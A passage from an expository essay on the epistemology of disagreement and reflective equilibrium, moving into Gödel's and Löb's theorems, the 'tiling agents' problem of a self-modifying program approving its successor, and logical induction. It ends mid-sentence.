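Elga's remedy is to conciliate about everything except disagreement itself. This looks like cheating, and he anticipates the complaint. Suppose a reader complains to *Consumer Reports* that its editors are rigorous about cars and toasters but always rate their own magazine first. Elga thinks the editors have a good answer. When they recommend a toaster, they present their recommendation as good advice, and they can't consistently do that while telling people that contrary advice is better. They would therefore have to rate their own magazine first whatever their standards were.

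The last point is also the answer's weakness. If consistency forces every rule to exempt itself, the exemption gives us no reason to prefer one rule to another. It would apply equally to Steadman's rule, or to a rule of deferring to astrologers about everything, including whether to defer to astrologers.

Elga's exemption also conflicts with the reasons for conciliating. Philosophers form their views about disagreement in the same fallible way as their other views. Christensen asks how someone who followed Elga's modified rule could explain having found the truth about rationality when so many equally able people had missed it. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that Elga has not given an independent reason for the exemption. He also rejects John Pittard's suggestion that the concern for deferring to others that motivates conciliation in ordinary disagreements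 doesn't motivate it in disagreements about disagreement.

The charge of arbitrariness seems partly right. Elga shows that a consistent rule may need to exempt itself, but one is still as likely as one's peers to be mistaken when the topic is disagreement.

A more radical response is to give up the rule. *Self-Undermining Conciliationism* (2021) argues that any defence of it will contain premises or reasoning that some peers dispute, so the defence will fail by the rule's own standard. The paper concludes that the rule is almost certainly false, but that goes too far. If every defence of the rule is open to dispute, people who follow it may never be entitled to be confident that it is right, but it could still be right, just as there may well be truths about the distant past for which nobody will ever have good evidence. Weintraub, in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues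 that many views about disagreement undermine themselves to some extent, so the difficulty is not limited to this rule.

### Following a rule while doubting it

Christensen accepts that the rule applies to itself but denies that this makes it incoherent. The rule requires Connie to lower her confidence in various claims, including the claim that the rule is correct. It doesn't require her to stop following it once she has done so. That would take a further principle, that people should form their beliefs by whichever rules they currently think are right. Without this principle, she can have a credence of 0.52 in internalism and 0.5 in conciliationism without contradiction, whereas a shopper can't buy only toaster X and also buy only toaster Y.

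The drawback is that Connie will sometimes form beliefs in a way she thinks is probably irrational. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. It usually seems bad. Suppose Aisha remained confident in her calculations while admitting that lack of oxygen had probably ruined them. Sophie Horowitz points out that Aisha could do this on many flights, count each answer as correct, and conclude from her excellent record that she had never been impaired. So if akrasia were always acceptable, this kind of self-check would be too.

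In a 2026 paper, Christensen tries to explain why Connie's case is different. He imagines Modini, a beginner in philosophy who follows the conciliatory rule. She meets more advanced students who think that rational people trust their own judgment and ignore evidence that they may be mistaken. Since these students know more philosophy, she comes to think they are probably right about rationality. She continues to conciliate because she cares more about having accurate beliefs than about being rational, and she expects that ignoring her own fallibility would give her inaccurate ones.

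Lewis's immodesty seems to rescue the rule here, because Modini still expects her method to be the most accurate even though she doubts that it is rational. But Christensen shows that this rescue doesn't always work, because philosophers also disagree about what accuracy is. Another student, Armod, started with a credence of 0.95 in some philosophical claim and lowered it to 0.75 after learning that experts disagree. The advanced students then persuade him, as his rule requires, that plain distance is the right measure of accuracy. By that measure, he now expects his credence of 0.75 to be off by 0.375 and his old one by only 0.275, so his method no longer seems to him to be the most accurate.

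Christensen still thinks Armod should stay at 0.75, just as someone with a biased coin should stay at 0.6 whatever they think about measures of accuracy. In his view, people can respond well to evidence without a theory of accuracy, and evidence that a belief is irrational matters only if it is also evidence that the thinking behind the belief was faulty. Aisha's evidence meets this condition, because people short of oxygen get their sums wrong. Armod has only learned that his belief fails a standard he has come to accept from the advanced students, which gives him no reason to think he misjudged the original question.

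This seems to be the best of the replies. Carroll's tortoise accepted every statement of a rule without ever using it, and Connie does the reverse, using a rule she only half believes. But the reply works only if conciliating is a good way to respond to evidence. If Steadman's rule is the right one, Connie shouldn't have lowered her credence, and the fact that she can keep following her own rule consistently doesn't defend it.

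One can at least compare the two rules on questions with known answers. Suppose two people answer many yes-or-no questions, and each is right half the time when they disagree. Their average Brier loss in these cases is 0.45 if both keep a credence of 0.95 in their own answers, and 0.25 if both move to 0.5. This result depends on their being equally good at these questions, which they can check by counting their correct answers. It also depends on using the Brier score, since both rules have an average loss of exactly 0.5 if loss is the absolute difference between the credence and the truth value (1 or 0).

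Connie and Steadman disagree about whether to conciliate. This is a conceptual question, meaning one with no accessible true answer to check against and no agreed method for settling it, so they can't count how often each of them has been right about such questions. They can still consider cases such as Aisha's and ask whether each rule's recommendation seems reasonable.

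## Adjusting rules and particular judgments to each other

If Steadman's rule implies that Aisha, the pilot who is short of oxygen, should trust her calculations, and this seems clearly wrong, that counts against the rule. But our judgment about Aisha could also be mistaken, and if the rule worked well everywhere else, that might be a reason to change our minds about her. Reflective equilibrium is the state people reach when they have adjusted general principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. Philosophers also use the name for the method of reaching it, which is the best-known account of how to start from standards one happens to accept and improve them.

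Nelson Goodman first proposed the method in the 1950s for rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it reflective equilibrium and used it to defend his theory of justice, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* Stich (1988) quotes Goodman's statement of the method in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*. On Goodman's account, we justify an inference by showing that it follows valid rules, and we justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we make and accept. We change a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admits that this looks circular but calls the circle virtuous, because "in the agreement thus achieved lies the only justification needed for either".

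Chisholm's particularists also start from cases, but they fit their criteria to the cases, whereas Goodman allows both rules and judgments to be revised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes judgments as the views a person actually holds, at any level of generality, and principles as attempts to represent that person's outlook.

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath had earlier compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea because they can never bring it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it. The comparison explains how people can repair their standards without first finding one that needs no support. It also assumes that the ship floats, and sailors soon notice when it doesn't. It's less obvious how people would notice that their standards for arguments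 were faulty.

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person's principles fit their judgments about the same subject. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, both also fit the person's other views, such as theories of meaning, knowledge or psychology. For example, psychology might explain why an invalid argument seems convincing to tired people, which would be a reason to discount that impression.

### A juror changes her rule and her mind

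Suppose Nora is on a jury. Somebody stabbed a man with a kitchen knife, and she must decide whether the accused did it. She begins with the rule that an observation is evidence for a hypothesis if the hypothesis would lead us to expect it.

1. The accused's phone was near the victim's house that night. We would expect this if he was the killer, so her rule counts it as evidence, and she agrees.
2. The accused owned a kitchen knife. We would expect this too, but nearly everybody owns one, and Nora is sure that it means almost nothing. She therefore replaces the rule with the likelihood ratio from Roxanne's dipstick test, and asks how much more likely an observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
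3. The police searched his flat the next morning and found no bloodstained clothes. Nora thinks that finding nothing tells us nothing, but her new rule disagrees. Suppose that a guilty man would have left such clothes there 40% of the time, and an innocent man never. Finding nothing then has a probability of 0.6 if he is guilty and 1 if he is innocent. If she thought before the search that he was as likely to be guilty as not, the probability of guilt is now (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375. She gives up her verdict.
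4. A month later, the police searched his office and again found nothing. A guilty man would have had time to get rid of the clothes, so this result is about equally likely either way. Her rule and her verdict agree that it means very little.

In the third round, Nora could have kept her verdict by applying the rule only to things that people find. But then a search could make a suspect look guiltier and never more innocent. Like Roxanne's test of her gauge, it could favor only one side. Nora finds this harder to accept than being wrong about the flat. The fourth case also suggests why she was wrong. Finding nothing tells us little after a poor search, and she had assumed the same of a good one.

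Nora took her first judgments for granted, but both her rule and one of her verdicts failed the check. The method didn't determine which of them to change, so she kept whatever she was surer of. Someone who was surer of other things would have made different changes.

### People who settle on the gambler's fallacy

In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued that some people who adjusted their rules and judgments to each other would end up with terrible rules. Many gamblers think that a seven becomes more likely each time they throw two dice and fail to get one, although the probability is 1/6 on every throw. Eleven misses in a row have a probability of about 0.13, but after ten misses the probability of an eleventh is still 5/6. As Stich describes the argument, gamblers often accept both the principle and the bets that go with it, even after thinking about them. An American logic textbook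 of 1874 also endorsed the fallacy.

One could reply that these gamblers haven't thought hard enough. Stich regards this as an empirical question and expects the evidence to go against Goodman's defenders. But he thinks the mere possibility of someone reaching reflective equilibrium with the gambler's fallacy is enough to refute the view that being justified just *is* being in reflective equilibrium. That view implies that such a person's bets would be justified.

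Defenders can also require wide equilibrium. A gambler who thinks about how dice work should notice that past throws don't affect later ones. Stich answers that people's wider views may be as strange as their rules of inference. A gambler might believe, for example, that luck is a force that evens things out. Stich and Nisbett had proposed counting only the equilibrium of people we regard as experts. Stich later gave this up, because experts could also go mad or follow a fashion, and if we define experts as people who reason well, we already need to know what good reasoning is.

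The objection seems decisive against the view Stich is attacking, but he chose the strongest reading of Goodman. On a weaker reading, reflective equilibrium is only evidence that a rule is good, and the gambler shows that this evidence can mislead. The gambler could get better evidence by recording the next throw after every run of ten misses. About one in six of those throws will be a seven. Wide equilibrium would help him most if it made him take account of this record, which doesn't depend on his rule or on his feelings about particular bets.

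### Different thinkers, different resting places

Stich has a more general objection, based on what he calls cognitive diversity. People may learn how to reason from those around them, as they learn a language, and different cultures may reason differently. He admits that the evidence for this is fragmentary and hard to interpret. If it is true, it raises the question of whether our way of reasoning is any better than other people's. Many philosophers try to answer by analysing what we mean by "justified" or "rational", but we probably learned those concepts from our culture too. If another culture's reasoning fits its concepts as well as ours fits our own, the fit gives neither group a reason to prefer its own way of reasoning.

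His example is a study of the Yoruba of West Africa by Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo. They reported that Yoruba speakers distinguish what a person has witnessed (*mo*) from what they believe on other grounds (*gbagbo*), and have no distinction matching the English one between knowledge and true belief. Most of what English speakers call scientific knowledge would not be *mo*, because people infer it or hear it from others. Somebody who adjusted their principles to judgments about *mo* could reach a different equilibrium from somebody who started with judgments about knowledge.

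A common reply, which Stich traces to Wittgenstein, is that justification has to end somewhere, and that it makes no sense to ask whether we should hold justified beliefs. Stich agrees that justification has to end somewhere, but he thinks it can go further than this, because we can ask whether our standards lead to true beliefs, help us control nature or make us happy. In his view, only people who value inherited standards for their own sake should care whether their reasoning conforms to them.

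This answer works well for prediction and control, because a bridge can fall down whatever its builders think about rationality. It works less well for truth in general. To find out whether a way of reasoning leads to the truth, people have to reason, and the two cultures may do so differently. Each could then conclude that its own methods are best, as the inductive and counter-inductive reasoners did.

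Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a related worry in 2010. As Freivogel (2023) reports in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, they grant for the sake of argument that each person who uses the method can end with only one set of rules and judgments, but they deny that people with different starting points will end with the same set. They conclude that the method is too weak to justify beliefs. Critics often attribute this weakness to the method's conservatism, since bad starting judgments may survive all the adjustments. The astrologer who fitted his rules to his horoscopes could now also drop the few horoscopes that don't fit, which would make his astrology more systematic but no more accurate.

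Some defenders answer that a person's initial judgments must have some credibility of their own. That would exclude the astrologer only if there is a standard for telling which judgments are credible. Others say that equilibrium is always provisional and that people should reconsider theirs when they learn that others have reached a different one. This seems sensible, but it is a version of the conciliatory rule, which Steadman rejects. If that rejection is part of his equilibrium, learning that Connie disagrees gives him no reason to reconsider.

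### When logic decides what fits

Nora used logic to work out that her rule conflicted with her verdict, and she never doubted the logic. Woods (2018), in *Against Reflective Equilibrium for Logical Theorizing*, argues that the method goes wrong when people apply it to logic, because they are then revising the same logic they use to check whether their beliefs fit together. Choosing a whole logic by its theoretical virtues has a similar difficulty, and Woods thinks the piecemeal method also has its own difficulty.

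McGee's election example can illustrate it. Suppose someone believes that modus ponens is always valid, and also judges that the argument about Reagan and Anderson is an invalid case of modus ponens. Goodman offers two ways to remove the conflict:

- Give up the belief that modus ponens is always valid.
- Give up the judgment about Reagan and Anderson.

But the person also has beliefs about what follows from what. If these are open to revision too, there are two more options:

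- Deny that "modus ponens is always valid" implies that this particular case is valid.
- Accept that it does, but deny that this conflicts with judging the case invalid.

These last two options would let someone remove any conflict between a general rule and a particular judgment, although they look like the smallest repairs because they change neither. Woods compares this to a plumber who watches a puddle spread across the floor and insists that the pipe is fine.

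One might reply that what follows from a theory doesn't depend on what people believe. Woods answers that people can use only what they have reason to believe follows from it. To work out the consequences of a logic, they need a theory of how its sentences and proofs are built, and if everything in logic is open to revision, they may revise that theory too.

Crispin Wright, who raised a version of this problem in 1986, concluded that people must hold part of logic fixed while they revise the rest. Others reply that this isn't necessary, because every logical belief might be revisable in *some* situation even if it is not reasonable to revise just any of them at any time. Woods accepts this but asks what makes a revision reasonable. The last two options seem unreasonable because they are ad hoc, meaning that they are designed to save a theory and explain nothing else. But whether one thing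 explains another depends on what follows from what, so a person who changes their logic may also change their view of which repairs are ad hoc. They could revise their logic to avoid one fault, find a different fault by the new logic's standards, and end up back where they started.

Woods thinks the best repair combines several theoretical virtues with a constraint he first proposed for comparing whole logics. Under this constraint, people should adopt a new logic only if it is no worse than their present one by the standards of both logics. He doubts that the result should still be called reflective equilibrium. *Reflective Equilibrium on the Fringe* also argues that the method fails for logic, where the real work is theoretical negotiation.

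This objection doesn't affect most uses of the method, because people who revise rules about evidence, or about when to trust experts, can keep their logic fixed. Even in logic, the example of the man who couldn't apply "all ravens are black" to the raven in the box suggests that the third option is much harder to carry out than to describe. Someone who refused to draw one consequence from a general rule would need some way to keep drawing the others. But if they found one, Goodman's description would give no reason to reject it.

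### A model of the adjustments

How serious these objections are depends partly on details that Goodman left open, such as how well a rule must fit particular judgments and how much people may change their minds. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turn the method into a procedure that a computer can follow.

The model begins with a list of sentences about some topic and their negations, and a list of valid arguments connecting them. A *position* is any set of these sentences. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. These cannot include both a sentence and its negation, but they can contradict each other in less obvious ways. A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences, which serve as its principles, and its *content* is everything that follows from them.

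An *achievement function*, *Z*, scores each combination of commitments and theory:

*Z* = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1, and no term can be greater than 1.

- Account measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. It equals 1 − (*D*/*N*)², where *N* is the number of sentences, not counting negations. *D* grows by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each consequence of the theory that the person hasn't accepted.
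- Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from a few principles. It equals 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)², where *p* is the number of principles and *c* is the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives. It equals 1 − (*L*/*N*)², where *L* is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or now denies.

The computer first chooses the theory that scores highest with the current commitments. It then holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that score highest with it. It repeats these two steps, breaking ties at random, until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

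In one of the modellers' examples there are seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. So 1 and 2 are rival principles, and each explains some of what a person might believe. Someone starts out accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The formulas give these scores:

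| Step | Change | *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts a theory with 2 and 3 as its principles | 0.9705 |
| 2 | Accepts 2, and rejects 1 and 4 | 0.9867 |
| 3 | Removes 3 from the theory | 0.9908 |
| 4 | Stops accepting 3 | 0.9918 |

At the start, a theory with 2 as its only principle would have scored just 0.9517. The formula for account squares the misfit, so each further failure lowers the score more when the fit is already poor. Once the person has rejected 4, the fit is good enough for the theory to leave out 3 as well. The person ends with a single principle that implies all their other commitments. They have denied one of their five initial beliefs and dropped another.

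At the first step, a theory with 1 and 7 as its principles would have scored the same as the one chosen. From there, the person would have ended up with 1 as their only principle, accepting 4 and denying 6. The same initial beliefs can therefore lead a person to either of two opposite conclusions with equal scores, depending on a random choice.

### What the simulations found

The modellers prove that the score never goes down and that the process always stops. It doesn't always stop at the best available combination, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points on the same seven sentences, and 95% of the end states had the highest possible score for their starting point. In 75% of those, the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else, which they call a *full* reflective equilibrium. They then ran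 their four worked examples 500 times with random weights, and the two figures fell to 88% and 65%.

These are good results for the process, but they measure success by the model's own score, which doesn't depend on whether the commitments are true. Suppose a gambler's only starting commitments are the principle that a seven becomes more likely with every miss and the items in the list that follow from it. His theory has one principle, fits his commitments perfectly and lets him keep all of them, so all three terms are 1, and so is *Z*, whatever the weights. His perfect score means that he has nothing to adjust, though it doesn't make him a better reasoner than someone with 0.9918, because the function is meant to compare states that a person could reach from one starting point.

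To study convergence, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences, each with two random starting points. The process could reach at least one full equilibrium in 13,621 of the resulting 26,000 cases, and in 10,440 of those it could reach only one. So in nearly a quarter of the successful cases, even a single thinker could reach different equilibria from the same starting point. In 2,444 pairs, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs, or about 27%, it was the same one.

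Freivogel also found that the share of pairs of people who could combine their commitments without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. He takes this as evidence that the method promotes agreement. But two sets of commitments can't be compatible if either contradicts itself, and many of the random starting sets did. Part of the increase must therefore come from people removing their own contradictions, which they could do without moving closer to each other. He also found a slight increase in the number of sentences on which the two people agreed.

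Freivogel ran a further simulation to test the charge that the method can justify anything, trying all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments. A median of 870 starting points per set led to a full equilibrium, and these reached only about 22 different equilibria. The method therefore rules out most combinations of beliefs. But in all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation in another, so in this small model anyone can defend any claim by choosing a suitable starting point. Freivogel replies that people who ended up so far apart should reconsider, but the model does not include any interaction between people.

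Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model in which people consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do when somebody thinks of a new counterexample. When a case conflicts with a person's principle, they can ignore their intuition, put the case off, change the principle, or become more tolerant of cases that don't quite fit it. Each person in the model always reaches an equilibrium, but people can still diverge even when they share intuitions, starting principles and ways of handling conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities agree, it is because their members talk to each other.

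*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) gives a reason not to rely too much on any of the exact percentages. It compared four versions of the 2021 model under a wide range of conditions. The results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences that Freivogel and Cacean could draw no general conclusion about how well any version performs.

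### What the modellers supplied

The computer adjusts theories and commitments, but the modellers have to choose the sentences and decide which follow from which. The model therefore can't represent a person who changes their mind about what follows from what. It avoids Woods's objection by holding the logic fixed, as Wright recommended. The modellers also acknowledge that their measure of account doesn't distinguish "green" from "grue". Anyone who wants to keep grue-like principles out of the theory has to leave them off the list of sentences.

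Real topics would also require much longer lists. Freivogel notes that a philosopher's reconstruction of the debate about one principle of precaution involves more than a hundred sentences, which gives over 3¹⁰⁰ possible positions. No computer could search them all, and he expects longer lists to produce more ties and more possible end states.

The modellers must set the weights too. Some critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative, and some defenders have claimed that it removes contradictions. Beisbart and colleagues point out that whether either claim is true depends on the weights, since a person who gives faithfulness a high weight will keep more of what they started with. Freivogel used weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, after searching for weights that often led to a full equilibrium.

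Beisbart and colleagues consider letting each person choose their own weights, but worry that the method would then seem arbitrary and give little specific advice. They also suggest looking for the weights that give the most plausible results in examples. This would mean adjusting a general rule to fit particular judgments, so people would be using reflective equilibrium to choose the weights. People would then have to decide how much simple weights matter compared with a close fit to their judgments about the examples.

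## Formal systems that reason about their own proofs

In the computer model of reflective equilibrium, the modellers decide which sentences follow from which, and none of the model's sentences are about that decision. Some formal systems do contain sentences about their own rules. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check whether a text is a proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, is an example. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence and every proof a number, which turns "there is a proof of this sentence" into a claim about numbers. We can therefore study mathematically what a system for arithmetic proves about its own reliability.

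### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let *T* be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic. *T* ⊢ *P* means that *T* proves *P*, and □*P* is the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "*T* proves *P*". A system is consistent if it doesn't prove any contradiction, such as 0 = 1, so the sentence Con(*T*), which expresses that *T* is consistent, is ¬□(0 = 1). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is:

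if *T* is consistent, then *T* does not prove Con(*T*)

An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the sentence that it is consistent. If Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to a system *T*, then a proof in *T* that *T* is consistent would show that *T* is inconsistent.

We might still hope that *T* proves, for each sentence *P*, "if I prove it, it is true", or □*P* → *P*. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this happens only where it is useless:

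if *T* ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then *T* ⊢ *P*

The proof resembles the paradox of the sentence "This sentence is not true". Suppose *T* ⊢ □*P* → *P*. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *P* ("if *T* proves *L*, then *P*").

1. If *T* proves *L*, it also proves □*L*, because checking a proof is a calculation that one can carry out in *T*. From *L* and □*L* it then proves *P*. This reasoning is itself simple enough to carry out in *T*, so *T* ⊢ □*L* → □*P*.
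2. We supposed that *T* ⊢ □*P* → *P*, so *T* ⊢ □*L* → *P*.
3. *L* is equivalent to □*L* → *P*, so *T* ⊢ *L*.
4. Since there is now a proof of *L*, *T* ⊢ □*L*.
5. From steps 2 and 4, *T* ⊢ *P*.

If *T* proved □*P* → *P* for every sentence *P*, it would prove every sentence and be inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case in which *P* is "0 = 1".

Someone who doubted a system wouldn't be reassured by its proof of its own consistency, so the lack of such a proof is less of a loss than it may seem. The theorems matter more to someone who insists on one before relying on a system.

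### A program that must approve its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied programs that require this. They wanted to model an AI that rewrites itself, and asked when it would approve a successor much like itself. They call such agents "tiling" because the same design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and moves them to a new setting only after proving that the setting won't cause a flood. Its owners want to replace it with a faster program that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule, but the old program must first prove that the replacement is safe. The new program is useful because it can find settings that the old one can't, so the old program can't work out all of the new one's choices in advance and check them one at a time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff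 therefore require that an agent be able to trust a successor whose decisions it can't predict, a requirement they call the Vingean principle.

The old program then needs a general reason for trust. For each setting *s*, it must prove:

□(*s* is safe) → *s* is safe

Suppose a program could prove, for every setting, that if its own axioms prove the setting safe, then the setting is safe. By Löb's theorem, it would also prove that every setting is safe, even a setting that floods the valley. A program whose axioms are true can't prove that, so it can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

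A program can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Let *S*₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let *S*₁ be *S*₀ with extra axioms stating, for each sentence, that if *S*₀ proves it, it is true. A program that uses *S*₁ can approve a successor that uses *S*₀. We can construct *S*₂ from *S*₁ in the same way, and repeat this to get stronger systems. A program that starts with *S*₅ can approve a successor with *S*₄, which can approve one with *S*₃, but each new program can prove less than the one before, which is a drawback if the replacements are meant to be improvements. After five replacements the program uses plain Peano arithmetic, and any further successor must use something weaker still.

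### Adding trust in stages

The same series of systems is less troubling if we start at the bottom. Someone who trusts what *S*₀ proves can add the axioms that make it *S*₁. They can't derive these axioms from *S*₀, but their trust in it seems to commit them to accepting them. Logicians call such axioms reflection principles. In his 1939 doctoral work, Alan Turing studied the effect of adding them repeatedly, and Solomon Feferman extended that work in 1962.

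The simplest version adds only the statement that the previous system is consistent. Each new system proves its predecessor consistent but not itself, so the process has no last stage. We can combine all the finite stages into one system and continue from there. Turing showed that for any true sentence of the form "every number has this property", where a computer can check the property for each number, some way of continuing just past the finite stages leads to a system that proves it. With a stronger reflection principle, Feferman proved the same kind of result for every true sentence of arithmetic, though he needed many more stages.

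To reach all of arithmetic by trusting oneself repeatedly, as these results seem to allow, we have to go beyond the finite stages, which requires a description of how the stages fit together. Only some of the many available descriptions lead to a proof of the sentence we care about. To pick one that does, we would generally need to know already that the sentence is true.

Adding an axiom that a formal system is consistent can reveal that one of the system's existing axioms is false. For example, suppose we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the new system is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. But it proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and since it includes Peano arithmetic, it also proves its own inconsistency. Adding an axiom that the new system is consistent therefore produces a contradiction. Other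 false axioms may never lead to a contradiction, however many consistency axioms we add, so a system that passes this test may still be wrong.

### Replacing truth by probability

Another approach is to stop demanding certainty. Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent system can't define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain the sentence "This sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced what it called a "loophole" in this theorem, found by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.) They considered assignments that give a probability to every sentence, including sentences about those same probabilities. Their principle is that for any sentence φ and any fractions *a* and *b*,

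if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1

The assignment gives probability 1 to statements that correctly place its own probabilities within any margin, however small. One test case is the sentence *G*, "The probability of *G* is less than 1/2".

- If P(*G*) were less than 1/2, the principle would make it certain that P(*G*) is less than 1/2. That is *G* itself, so P(*G*) would be 1.
- If P(*G*) were greater than 1/2, it would be certain that *G* is false, so P(*G*) would be 0.

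P(*G*) can be neither above nor below 1/2, so it is exactly 1/2. The assignment gives probability 1 to the claim that P(*G*) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and also to the claim that it lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001. But it gives probability 1/2 to the claim that P(*G*) is below 1/2. The paradox disappears because the assignment never represents its own probabilities with perfect precision.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that such assignments exist, but the proof gives no way to compute one, which a program for the dam would need.

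### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method, which a computer could in principle carry out, meant to give reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has calculated whether they are true. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require us to be as sure of it as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. We can't be that sure until we have calculated the digit.

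"Logical Induction" describes a market with a share for each mathematical sentence, which pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on a given day is the price of that sentence's share that day. A separate process slowly publishes theorems. The traders are programs that use the prices so far to choose what to buy and sell. Each trader must be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to choose its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

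We judge a trader by what its holdings would be worth under each way of labeling the sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A market meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no efficient trader exploits it.

The criterion doesn't mention good reasoning, but it has many consequences:

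- If the price of a conjecture kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy one share at 40, sell it at 60, and repeat this forever. So the price of every sentence must eventually settle.
- If the price of a published theorem stayed at 90 cents, a trader could make 10 cents a share by buying more every day. So the price must approach $1.
- If no efficient trader can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as *n* grows. At 8 cents, a trader who kept buying would profit on average.

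These traders can do more than the methods in Schurz's meta-induction, which all had to predict the weather. For example, when a sentence is priced below its double negation, a trader can buy the sentence and sell the double negation without estimating whether either is true or even interpreting them.

### How to set the prices

It isn't obvious that any computable market meets the criterion, since there are infinitely many traders. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one as follows.

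1. List all the efficient traders, and let the *k*th start trading on day *k*. Give each a range of budgets, so that it can't lose more than a fixed amount.
2. Combine the traders into one large trader, giving those further down the list smaller and smaller shares of the total.
3. On day *n*, look at the orders the large trader would place at various prices. Search for prices at which these orders could gain it at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

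Over all days, the large trader can therefore gain less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. If any trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, because it places a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and the other traders' losses are limited. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

Step 3 works only because traders must change their orders gradually as prices change. Suppose a share pays $1 if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change gradually must reach a price between buying and selling at which it does neither. The prices of such sentences end up extremely close to 50 cents, much as P(*G*) was exactly 1/2.

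### What the market learns about proofs, and about itself

A logical inductor can do something similar to what Gödel ruled out. Suppose the published theorems come from Peano arithmetic. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price on day *n* of "there is no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols" approaches $1. The same holds for any other consistent theory, even one stronger than Peano arithmetic, so this trust isn't limited to weaker theories the way it was for the dam programs.

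A logical inductor does no better on these sentences than a method that assumes every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction, but it also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists one inconsistent theory per day, the price on day *n* of "the *n*th theory is inconsistent" approaches $1 as *n* grows, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to have been found by then. A theory can therefore fail this check. The price of the general sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent", however, settles strictly between $0 and $1, because neither the sentence nor its negation is a theorem.

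The result closest to what the dam program needed is about the market's own later prices. In Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues' (2017) *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a summary of the theory, logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". Very roughly, this means

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

where E_now is the expected value by today's prices. Suppose that a conjecture costs 20 cents today. If we ask what it would be worth today on the assumption that its price next month will be above 95 cents, the answer is at least about 95 cents.

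We can see why from a market that breaks this rule. Ticket A pays $1 if the conjecture is true and its price next month is above 95 cents. Ticket B pays $1 if the conjecture's price next month is above 95 cents, whether or not the conjecture is true. Today A costs 30 cents and B costs 40, which implies that the conjecture is worth only 30/40 = 75 cents if its price next month is above 95 cents. A trader buys one A for 30 cents and sells 0.95 of a B for 38 cents, gaining 8 cents. If the conjecture's price next month isn't above 95 cents, both tickets are worthless and the trader keeps the 8 cents. If it is, the trader owes 95 cents for B, but A is now a share in the conjecture, which sells for more than 95 cents. The trader profits either way, and could repeat this without limit if the market kept making such mistakes.

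The exact theorem needs more care:

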